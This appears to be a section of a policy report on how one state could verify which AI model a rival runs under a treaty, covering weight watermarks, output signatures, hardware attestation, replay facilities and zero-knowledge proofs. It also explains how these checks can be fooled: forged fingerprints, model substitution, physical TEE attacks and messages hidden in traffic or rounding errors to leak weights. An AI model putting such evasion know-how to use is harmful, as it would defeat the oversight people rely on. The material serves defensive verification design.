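In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues published what they believed was the first method for planting a watermark in a neural network's weights, to help owners detect unauthorised copies. The owner chooses a message of ones and zeros and a secret key, which is a table of numbers. To read one digit of the message, the owner multiplies certain weights by the numbers in a row of the key and adds up the results. The digit is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

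For example, if the three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the key row (1, 2, −1) gives a total of 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the digit is 0. The row (0.5, −1, 1) gives 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.85, so the digit is 1. During training, an extra penalty pushes the weights towards values that give the right message.

Neural networks have so many weights that planting a watermark in them hardly affects performance. Uchida and colleagues planted a 256-digit watermark in an image classifier, and its error rate was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. The watermark survived fine-tuning and remained complete after they removed 65% of the weights. However, the verifier needs access to the weights to read it. If South had that access, it could compute a hash of the weights, which is simpler and would also detect changes that leave the watermark intact.

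An owner can check other watermarks by querying the model. The owner trains the model to give a particular response to a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase, and later sends the trigger to a suspicious service. Researchers often call these marks fingerprints, although the owner plants them deliberately.

Whether such a mark survives fine-tuning depends on the scheme. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely erased one older trigger-response mark and made another unreliable. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two older schemes succeeded 0–40% of the time after fine-tuning on French conversations, while the paper's new scheme succeeded every time. The marks in *DNF* (2026) worked every time at first and 62–91% of the time after further training. Those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) mostly survived both fine-tuning and compression. Each paper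 presents its own new scheme, so its comparisons with older ones deserve some caution.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) lists other things that can weaken trigger-based marks, including compression, merging with another model and a different system prompt. Developers have responded by spreading the mark across a model's ordinary behaviour on some subject, which makes it harder to erase. The mark in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) survived fine-tuning in all four reported tests. It could also pass to a new model trained on the marked model's answers (distillation) if those answers included a little material on the relevant subject.

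### Signatures that arise from the weights

Other identifying traits exist without anyone planting them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found one in the geometry of a model's outputs. Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales a vector of internal numbers to a fixed length, so all such vectors lie on a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates them, which turns the sphere into an ellipse, and each model has its own ellipse.

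Suppose a model has only two dimensions, and its final layer multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. Every output (x, y) from this model then satisfies (x/3)² + y² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) passes, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The output (1.8, 0.9) gives 1.17, so this model did not produce it. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but the check still needs only one output.

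Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from four open models. The model that produced an output always fitted it several orders of magnitude better than the others did. The method also distinguished a finished model from its second-to-last saved version. The verifier needs detailed log probabilities and the parameters of the final layers, but not the rest of the weights or the prompt.

An outsider would find this signature very hard to forge. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that reconstructing the ellipse of a model with 70 billion weights would take over 33 million outputs, costing more than $16 million, and thousands of years of computation with their software. But the model's owner already has the parameters and does not need to reconstruct the ellipse.

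A newer signature, described in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026), uses the order in which a model ranks possible next tokens and doesn't require their probabilities. The model's final layer can produce only a small fraction of the conceivable orders. For example, suppose it multiplies a single internal number h by 3, 1 and 2 to score tokens A, B and C. If h is positive, the order is A, C, B, and if h is negative, it is B, C, A. The other four orders cannot occur. A different model that multiplies by 2, 3 and 1 can produce only B, A, C and C, A, B, so a single ranking shows which of the two models produced it.

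Very small changes to the weights can destroy this signature. In a test on a small model, one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 left the model unable to produce any of the 100 full rankings collected before the step. Lowering the precision of the weights also destroyed the match. The 2026 study also proved that constructing a final layer to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P equals NP. The proof does not show how hard a typical case is, or whether someone could forge individual rankings without reproducing the layer.

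Fragility would suit South, which wants to know about any change, but the verifier would need long rankings. The researchers needed the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish Olmo 3, a model with 8 billion weights, from its further-trained version. A treaty could oblige North to provide rankings that long. More seriously, both signatures depend only on the last part of the model, so a match provides no evidence about the earlier layers. Those layers contain most of the weights in a large model, and fine-tuning can change them without changing the last part.

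| Method | What the verifier needs | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Questions, plus reference answers or a copy of the model | Detectable if behaviour changes enough |
| Watermark in the weights | Weights and the secret key | The mark usually survives |
| Trigger-response mark | Questions and the secret trigger | Some marks survive and others disappear |
| Ellipse signature | Log probabilities and final-layer parameters | Breaks if the final layers change |
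| Ranking signature | Long token rankings and the final layer | Breaks if the final layer changes |

### When the owner is the suspect

Watermarks were a response to theft. A company marks its model so that, if somebody steals it, the company can look for the mark in the thief's product. The thief wants to remove the mark, so a good watermark survives fine-tuning, compression and other alterations.

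Unlike a thief, who wants to remove the watermark from a stolen model, North owns the model and controls the service, and if it cheats, it will want a different model to carry the watermark. Liu and colleagues distinguish removal, which makes the verifier reject a true claim about a model's identity, from forgery, which makes it accept a false one. A watermark could survive every attempt at removal and still be easy to forge. South needs a watermark that resists forgery, and resistance to removal helps it little because North has no wish to remove the watermark.

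Surviving fine-tuning is a drawback here. If North's engineers retrain the patrol model in June, a robust watermark will still be there in July, and South will wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Zhu and colleagues note that developers generally design fingerprints to remain stable when a model is fine-tuned, whereas an auditor wants to detect the fine-tuning.

If South planted the watermark itself and kept the key secret, North could not easily add the mark to an unrelated model. But North would still have the marked weights, and any fine-tuned copy would probably inherit a robust mark. *The Shape of Ownership* suggests that a distilled model could too. North might also reasonably refuse to let a rival alter the weights of a model that directs its ships.

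Research on forgery has mostly concerned disputes over who owns a model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) notes that most schemes for settling these disputes concentrate on dishonest suspects, and it examines dishonest accusers who claim somebody else's independent model as their own. North owns both models, so it would not be making a false claim of ownership. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) is more relevant to South because it shows that a provider can make a substitute pass as another model. It demonstrates this against four fingerprinting methods and in three model families.

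Natural signatures could still help when someone denies that their model produced an output. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the details of a company's ellipse. If the company later denied that its model had produced a harmful answer, the third party could check the answer's log probabilities against the ellipse. Similarly, if North sent a patrol order with its log probabilities and later disowned it, a match would be good evidence that the order came from a system with the inspected model's final layers. It would not show that the earlier layers were unchanged, or that the same system had written any of North's other orders.

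## Can hardware certify which weights are loaded?

North controls both the service that answers South's questions and the weights that would carry a watermark or signature. South could get more independent evidence from the processor. Many server processors and AI chips now include a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part that isolates a computation from the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, a TEE can also sign a statement about the software and data it has loaded, which someone far away can check.

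Chipmakers developed TEEs largely for cloud computing, where a hospital might process patient records on a rented machine without letting the cloud company read them. South has a harder problem than the hospital, because North both owns the machine and supplies the software that runs inside the protected part.

### Remote attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines a common vocabulary for these checks. The procedure has five steps when applied to North's patrol server.

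1. The manufacturer puts a private signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the chip's signatures, but anyone can check them with the public key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses such a key into its AI chips during manufacture and never exposes it to software.
2. The machine measures its software as it starts. Fixed code hashes the first program before running it, that program hashes the operating system, and so on. The machine stores each hash where later programs cannot alter it.
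3. South sends a fresh challenge, a random number that North could not have predicted.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and South's number.
5. South checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and confirms that the number is the one it sent. It then compares the hashes with approved values, which it could have recorded during the inspection.

These checks block several obvious tricks. If North sends a report it saved in March, the report will contain the wrong number. If North alters the software, the hash will change. A program that imitates a chip will have no certified key to sign with.

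The random number shows only that the chip signed the report after South sent the challenge. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the machine may have taken the measurements long before, and that its state may change immediately afterwards. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. South could repeat the challenge every hour, but if the machine measures its software only when it starts, each new report will contain the same hashes.

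### From the start-up software to the weights

Measuring the machine at start-up doesn't cover the weights, because a server normally reads them from a disk after it has started. North could pass the check with approved software and then have that software load a different weights file.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, published a solution called Modelwrap in February 2026. The description and performance figures below come from Tinfoil itself.

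Modelwrap relies on a Merkle tree, which reduces a large file to one short hash while still letting a computer check any small part of the file separately. Suppose a file has four blocks, A, B, C and D, and H stands for hashing. The computer hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, which is the root:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) ).

To check block C, the computer needs only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. It uses these to recalculate the root. If somebody has changed C, the result will not match.

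Modelwrap uses blocks of 4 kilobytes and combines 128 hashes at a time. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million such blocks, but connecting any one of them to the 32-byte root takes only five hash calculations. Modelwrap then ties the root to the start-up measurement:

1. Whoever prepares the model calculates the root of its weights. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the calculation.
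2. The operating system receives the root among its start-up settings. The machine measures these settings, so a different root would change the signed report.
3. A component of the Linux operating system, dm-verity, checks each block when the server reads it from the disk. If the block does not fit the root, the server gets an error message instead of the data.

The signed report therefore shows that the machine can read only the committed weights from that disk, even if it has not read them yet. Android phones have checked their system software this way since 2013, so the mechanism is well tested.

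Modelwrap also works for private weights. The owner calculates the root, and users can confirm that it stays the same without seeing the model. In a treaty, South's inspectors could calculate the root themselves while they had access to the file, and use that root as the recorded hash.

Modelwrap checks every read. Checking the whole file once beforehand would be simpler, but the machine's owner could then swap the data on the disk between the check and the loading.

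The overhead is small. The tree adds about 0.8% to the stored file's size, since each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash. Preparing a 554-gigabyte model took Tinfoil 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer than usual, but a server typically does this only once, when it starts.

Once the weights are in the AI chip's memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so the model runs at full speed. From then on, South depends on the TEE to keep outsiders from changing the memory, and on the approved software not to change it from inside. For example, if that software could update the model over a network, North could use that function to change the weights without touching the disk. South's inspectors would have to examine the server software as carefully as the model, and make sure that the measurement covers the system prompt and sampling settings.

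### Linking an audit to a later answer

Modelwrap shows which weights a server can load, but South also needs to know what those weights produced. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system that uses TEEs both to test a model and to sign its later answers.

- **Preparation** is optional. A TEE compresses the model and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
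- **Audit** uses a TEE to keep each side's secrets from the other. The developer and the auditor first confirm through remote attestation that the TEE is running the agreed program. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement with the score and the hashes of the model and test.
- **Inference** begins with a TEE fetching the published statements. The developer loads a model, and the TEE stops if its hash does not match. For each request, the TEE returns the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the request, the answer and the audit score.

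The signed answers would be evidence that the inspected model produced the outputs attributed to it. If North's patrol orders came with such statements, South could check which model wrote any given order and what the input was. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use in court, where the operator of a self-driving car could prove that the audited model was driving at the time of an accident.

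A prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It was tested on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic requests. The comparison was a 16-bit version running on an unprotected AI chip.

| | Compressed model in the TEE | 16-bit model on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 58.9% |
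| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Much of the difference in price arose because the prototype ran on ordinary processors. Without a TEE, these cost $2.61 for the same amount of text, or 21.7 times as much as the AI chip, and the TEE raised the price by a further factor of 2.2. (Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 as the whole increase over the AI chip, but the prices they list imply a factor of about 48.)

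TEEs on AI chips add far less overhead. Nvidia tested Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, on its Blackwell Ultra chips and found that turning on the protection reduced throughput by between 1% and 7.5%. This is the manufacturer's own benchmark, but even a loss several times larger would be acceptable for a patrol model.

The preparation stage would be risky in a treaty because it lets a developer audit the compressed version and deploy the original, on the grounds that the two behave similarly. North could train the two versions to behave differently, so South should insist on an audit of the exact version North deploys.

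The system also starts each session in a fresh environment with no stored data. This prevents one conversation from secretly influencing the next, but a patrol model may need a record of last week's events. North would have to supply that history with each request, and the signature would show what history the model received but not whether it was true.

### Attesting to properties of secret software

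North might let inspectors examine the weights but refuse to share the surrounding software, perhaps because the code reveals how its ships communicate. South could then confirm that a program with a certain hash was running, but would not know what the program did.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, October 2026) proposes a solution that uses two programs running in TEEs. The code or finished files of both programs are public, so both sides can inspect them.

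The first program builds an application from North's secret source code and signs a certificate linking the hash of the source code to the hash of the application. The second program tests the same source code and signs a certificate linking its hash to the test results. South checks that the two certificates refer to the same source code and build settings, and that the application's hash matches the one in North's attestation report. If everything matches, the running application was built from the source code that produced those test results, and South has seen neither the code nor the application.

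A similar method could work for secret weights. A public testing program would run a benchmark on them and certify the score together with their hash, and a public server program would later report the hash of the weights it had loaded. Imamura only sketches this version. The prototype runs on an Intel processor and scans Python programs for security flaws. It produces a certificate but does not carry out the rest of the procedure.

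The value of a certificate depends on the test behind it. A search that finds no crashes in a program is weaker evidence than a mathematical proof that the program cannot crash. A developer could also run many tests and show only the favourable certificates. Imamura therefore recommends that the verifier specify the required tests in advance, which a treaty could do. But a certified benchmark score would not rule out a hidden trigger in the weights, so this method could not replace inspecting the patrol model. It would be more useful for the software around the model.

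### Which AI chips support attestation

Nvidia introduced these protections with its Hopper generation of AI chips, which includes the H100. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the AI chip needs to be paired with a suitable Intel or AMD processor that has its own TEE. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000.

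Large models have to run on several chips, which makes protection harder. On the H100 and H200, Nvidia offers a mode that attests eight AI chips and the four switches connecting them, but leaves the links between the chips unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links. Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so. It has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*.

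| Nvidia system | Largest protected group | Links between AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8 chips | Not encrypted |
| B200 | 8 chips | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 chips | Encrypted |

The verifier has more to check in larger groups. Attesting dozens of AI chips, processors and switches as a single system is a challenge, according to the description of an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Birkholz and colleagues describe an arrangement for devices with many parts, in which one part collects the evidence from the others and passes it on. South would need valid evidence from every part that could read or change the model's calculations.

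Other manufacturers offer similar features. Google has extended its protections to its own AI chips, called TPUs, starting with the sixth generation. Its trusted machines run only attested software and check one another before they exchange data. AMD advertises encrypted memory, encrypted links and attestation of individual devices for its Helios racks.

A machine can support attestation without using it. On Nvidia's systems, the operator has to switch on the protected mode for all the AI chips in a server. A treaty would have to require this mode on the machines that run the patrol model.

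### What a valid report proves

Suppose South receives a valid report from a patrol server that uses Modelwrap. The report proves that a chip with a certified key signed it after South sent the challenge. It also proves that the machine recorded the approved hashes for its start-up software and settings, including the root of the inspected weights. If the approved software can get weights only from the checked disk, the server can run only the inspected model. This conclusion assumes that the signing key is still secret, that the TEE isolates the computation, and that South correctly understood the software it approved.

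Such a report is good evidence that the inspected file is the one loaded. It also helps show that nobody has changed the model since the inspection, because fine-tuned weights would have a different root and the server would refuse to read them. Signed answers can add evidence about what the model produced.

The attestation report doesn't cover other machines or what people do with the model's output. It would still be valid if an undeclared model ran on the next server, or if a staff officer replaced the model's orders with different ones.

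Signatures would let South tell the model's orders from the officer's, if South could see which orders the ships received. Equipment can also check the source of its commands. For example, Birkholz and colleagues note that devices in power grids and chemical plants could accept commands only from controllers that pass attestation. North's ships could do the same if a TEE held the credentials needed to command them, though the captains could still override the equipment.

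### Trusting the chip, the keys and the building

Remote attestation requires trusting the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a factory may generate a chip's private key on another machine and copy it into the chip. Anyone who kept a second copy could forge reports that South couldn't tell from real ones. The risk is smaller if the chip generates its own key and never releases it. Even then, the manufacturer decides which keys to certify, so it could certify one that belongs to no real chip.

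A company might never do this to its customers, but a government could order it to. If the patrol server's chips came from a company in North, South would have to worry about forged reports. If they came from South, North would have to worry about hidden functions that leak the weights or shut down its patrol system in a crisis. Both would more easily accept a manufacturer in a third country, though each might suspect the other of influencing it.

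Nvidia's protection depends on a processor from Intel or AMD as well as Nvidia's own chip, so South has to trust both manufacturers. Nvidia also runs an online service that checks reports against approved values, but if South used it, South would be trusting Nvidia for the verdict as well as the chip. South would do better to compare the values itself.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step separately on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can later rely on the attestation from the manufacturer it trusts most. But every TEE handles the secret weights, so a failure in any of them could leak the model. If three TEEs each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 27%.

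Verification also depends on who holds the keys that sign individual answers. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a chain of signatures from a model's training data to each of its outputs. The proposal expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard. It gives the root key to the provider, which suits a customer who trusts the provider but fears tampering by outsiders. But North could use such a key to sign another model's answers. South would need a signing key that the TEE generates and never releases, with the matching public key in the attestation report.

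Physical access is another weakness, because North keeps its machines in its own buildings. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat widely used TEEs. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because its products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel kept its similar position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia promises protection against "basic physical attacks", but Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope.

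This limit may be reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, whose operator guards its buildings and would lose customers if it attacked its own machines. It is poorly suited to a treaty, because North might want to deceive South and could work on the machines in private for months.

South could reduce the risk by recording the public key of each of North's chips during the inspection and accepting reports only from those chips. Birkholz and colleagues describe this kind of direct trust in particular devices and note that it is often based on physical possession. Recording the keys would stop North from using a key it had extracted from another chip in a laboratory, but North could still attack the recorded chips after the inspectors left.

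Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the TEEs that build and test software, and suggests cloud companies as candidates. This could work for an occasional test, but North would be much less willing to run its patrol model in a foreign company's data centre, where the host could cut off service during a crisis.

A state that makes its own AI chips would hold all of these roles. Google is already in a similar position because it designs its TPUs and runs the data centres that use them, although its private AI service also relies on an AMD-based TEE, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). If North designed the chips, certified the keys and guarded the building, a valid report would give South little more than North's word. South would then need either joint control of the machines or a way of checking that does not require both sides to trust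 the same chip.

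## How can rivals check a computation if neither trusts the other's chips?

For about three decades, nuclear arms control researchers have tried to build electronic equipment that both sides of a treaty could trust. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complex, and a saboteur can alter one by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

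Cankaya therefore suggests doing without a chip that both sides trust. Each side would use its own computers and compare its results with the other's. The only parts both would have to trust are simple ones, such as optical fibres and glass splitters, which contain no electronic logic and can be inspected by both sides.

### One patrol order, from recording to replay

Suppose North runs its patrol model on a few hundred AI chips that connect to the outside world only through a handful of optical cables. The model receives a report that a freighter has stopped in the strait and responds with an order to send a ship. In a design by Cankaya and colleagues, which the working draft builds on, a device on the cables records both the report and the order.

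1. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, picks up the report on its way in and the order on its way out. The tap cannot tell them apart from any other traffic.
2. A filter called an active warden cleans the traffic. Each packet of data has a header with technical fields in which North could hide messages. The warden overwrites these fields, partly with random numbers, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
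3. The tap computes a hash of each group of packets and sends South only the hashes.
4. A glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives North a copy of everything South receives. North recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. North stores the original data, along with an index of which hashes belong to which request.

Neither side can choose the warden's random numbers, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. The devices then reveal both numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. If North picked 0110 and South picked 1100, the warden uses 1010.

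The hashes now commit North to this record. Some weeks later, South begins the second half of the procedure by picking one of the hashes at random, which turns out to be the patrol order's.

1. South sends the hash through a one-way link into a sealed facility inside North's data centre.
2. North supplies the traffic behind the hash, the index entry and the settings needed for replay.
3. North, South and a third party each have their own computer in the facility, built from separately sourced parts. Each computer checks the traffic against the hash, extracts the report and runs the model on it.
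4. Each computer checks that the replay produces the recorded order, and that the weights and code are on a list that both sides have approved.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the facility, and both sides see it. When nothing is wrong, the result can consist of just the hashes that South asked about.

South's inspectors would have added the patrol model's hash to the approved list at the end of the inspection. If North had used a fine-tuned copy to write the order, a replay with the approved weights would give different numbers. If a staff officer inside the data centre had typed the order, the replay would not produce it. An extra instruction added to the report would pass the replay because it was part of the input, but the facility's software could search for it in the recorded traffic.

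South may not make AI chips of its own. Cankaya suggests that it could pair a fast, untrusted AI chip with a small, simple computer that it trusts. The small computer gives the chip the report but withholds the recorded order, then compares the chip's answer with the record. Without the recorded order, a sabotaged chip can't simply return the expected answer.

Parts of this system have precedents. CIVET, a system for nuclear inspections, uses simple hardware to analyse measurements of a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic in Frankfurt.

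*AI 2040*, a policy plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes a simpler arrangement. It also uses network taps and a list of approved weights and code, but only the verifier has to trust the replay server, so several computers don't have to agree. North is more exposed, however, because South's server would handle North's secrets. North would depend on physical barriers and strict limits on outgoing data to keep them from leaking.

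### How many records does South have to check?

Suppose a share p of North's records is false. A record that South picks at random is genuine with probability 1 − p, and n such records are all genuine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. South's chance of picking at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records are false and South checks 300, it has a 95.1% chance of finding at least one false record, since the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

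South can also use the formula to interpret a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. If a larger share than this were false, the chance that n checks would all come back clean would be below 5%. The table shows the values Cankaya calculates.

| Checks, all clean | False share ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of catching a 0.1% false share |
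|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. As long as that total is much larger than n, 3,000 checks are as informative about a trillion records as about a million.

The result holds only if the records include every output, North commits to them before it learns which ones South will check, South chooses at random, and checking a false record always exposes it. If checks exposed only half of the false records they examined, 300 clean checks would rule out a share of false records above about 2% instead of 1%.

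Sampling would still probably miss a single false order among a million. But South could check every order if North's patrol model writes few enough of them. Replaying each order would take roughly as much computing as writing it, multiplied by the number of computers in the facility. Two governments could manage that for one model, but not for a commercial service with billions of requests a day. To stop a false order before it reached the ships, each order would have to wait for its replay.

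### Getting the same answer twice

Because of rounding differences, an honest record might fail a careless replay. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary inference software on Nvidia chips gives identical results down to the last bit if the replay matches five conditions:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed format actually used
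- the way the operator divided the model among several chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. North would also have to record the temperature and the random numbers used to pick words.

The experiments revealed one real exception. Some software for integer-compressed weights adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so even the same machine can't reliably repeat the result. An agreement could forbid such software.

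Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of Nvidia chip round numbers. In a test on parts of a model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values matched those of the real chip. South could therefore replay North's work without an AI chip. This is slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could replay enough samples for strong statistical assurance.

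North could instead use deterministic software, which makes batch size irrelevant. Cankaya puts the throughput loss from an early version at about 20%, and the Thinking Machines speed test described earlier implies a loss of 38%. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reported minimal overhead for its V4 model, so the slowdown may no longer be a serious obstacle.

Deterministic software has a less obvious drawback for South. With ordinary software, if North slips an unreported request into a batch, the rounding of the other results often changes, and a replay can reveal this. Deterministic software removes that evidence. (The evidence isn't always there anyway. In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting how a model processed its input once texts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.)

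Exact replay would be much harder to maintain across a whole fleet than in an experiment. One change of Nvidia software versions altered a model's internal values by 1–5%, while a later update made no difference on the chip Cankaya tested. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) found that models that turn text into lists of numbers gave slightly different results on two common families of processor. In one compressed format, the results also shifted by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch. A fleet with four types of chip, five software versions and three ways of dividing the model could have 60 configurations, and the facility would have to keep a working copy of each for as long as South could challenge old records. Cankaya's program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle models that use only part of their weights for each token, as most frontier models do.

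This objection is strong against a treaty that covers every AI service in a country, but weaker against one that covers a single patrol model, because North could run that model on a few identical servers and change their software only at agreed times. In Cankaya's tests, different chips of the same type gave identical results.

South could also tolerate small mismatches, but then North could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a tolerant replay leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A patrol model produces far less text, but even 1,000 tokens could carry 100 hidden bits, enough for a short coded order from an undeclared system.

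### Proving the result without showing the weights

Replay exposes North's weights to South's computer. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here, the statement would be that the weights with the recorded hash turn a given report into a given order. North would produce the proof on its own chips, and South could check it on any computer it trusted.

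Such proofs rely on ways to check a calculation without repeating it. Suppose North claims that multiplying the matrices (tables of numbers) A and B gives C, where

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3] and C = [4 6; 10 12],

with a semicolon between rows. South picks two random numbers, say r = (5, 7). It multiplies B by r to get (10, 26), and multiplies A by that to get (62, 134). Multiplying C by r also gives (62, 134), so the claim passes. If North had changed the 12 to 13, the second number would be 141 and the claim would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the standard way of repeating the calculation takes 69 billion. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks of this general kind, on numbers that stay hidden from the verifier.

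Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. Anchuri and colleagues put the typical overhead at a thousand times the original computation or more, because the prover has to do cryptographic work for every small step. zkLLM, a proof system for language models, took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had correctly processed 2,048 tokens.

That would be hopeless if North had to prove every answer, but sampling makes it affordable. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya works out what this would mean for a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day:

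| Chips producing proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs per day | False share ruled out by a clean day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | Above 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | Above 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | Above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | Above 0.0028% |

Cankaya extends the estimate to a model 100 times larger by assuming that each proof would take only ten times as much computation, in line with zkLLM's results on smaller models. This is probably optimistic, since a proof has to account for every weight. If the computation grew in proportion to the model's size, 1,000 chips would produce about 1,080 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.28%.

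Long texts also take longer to prove. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so proving even one token at the end of a long conversation means proving the work on the whole conversation. The average request on one large AI marketplace in late 2025 had about 6,000 tokens, according to figures that Cankaya cites. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to length, a proof for 6,000 tokens would take 39 minutes, and 100 chips could rule out a false share above 0.08%. At 100,000 tokens, a proof would take 11 hours, and the limit would rise to about 1.4%. The actual proving time would grow faster than this, because part of the calculation compares each token with all the earlier ones.

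North could shorten the proofs by committing to the model's stored intermediate results after every token. South would then pick one step at random, and North would prove only that step. But each step becomes a separate record, and one false record can make the rest of the order wrong. North could alter the stored results at a single step and then continue honestly, and all the later steps would pass. To be confident about a whole order, South would have to check most of its steps.

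Zero-knowledge proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips normally use rounded decimals. A proof may therefore confirm a result slightly different from the chip's, which again leaves room for hidden messages. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding efficiently in a proof for a large model. zkLLM hides a model's weights but reveals its architecture, which North might also want to keep secret.

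### Opening only part of the calculation

Two protocols from 2026 need much less computation because they don't prove every step. In both, the prover commits to a record of the model's internal values, and the verifier then asks to see a random part of it.

In the March 2026 protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the prover commits to the value of every neuron (a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer). The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and continues back to the input. For each one, the prover reveals the neuron's inputs and weights, and the verifier repeats the calculation. If the inputs are 2 and 0.3 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 0.7, so a committed sum of 0.9 would fail the check.

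For Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, the costs compare as follows:

| | zkLLM | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove or commit | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | 3.4 megabytes |
| Time to check | 2.36 seconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records by adjusting the internal values until they fitted the genuine weights. In about 3.5 million path checks on the language model, no forgery came close to the real values.

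However, a state could make a smaller change than substituting another model. If a prover falsifies one neuron in a layer of N, a random path passes through it with probability at most 1/N. With 4,096 neurons in the layer, South would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. At 3.4 megabytes per path, checking a single answer would take roughly 40 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Each path also reveals some of the weights, so after enough checks South would have a large part of North's model.

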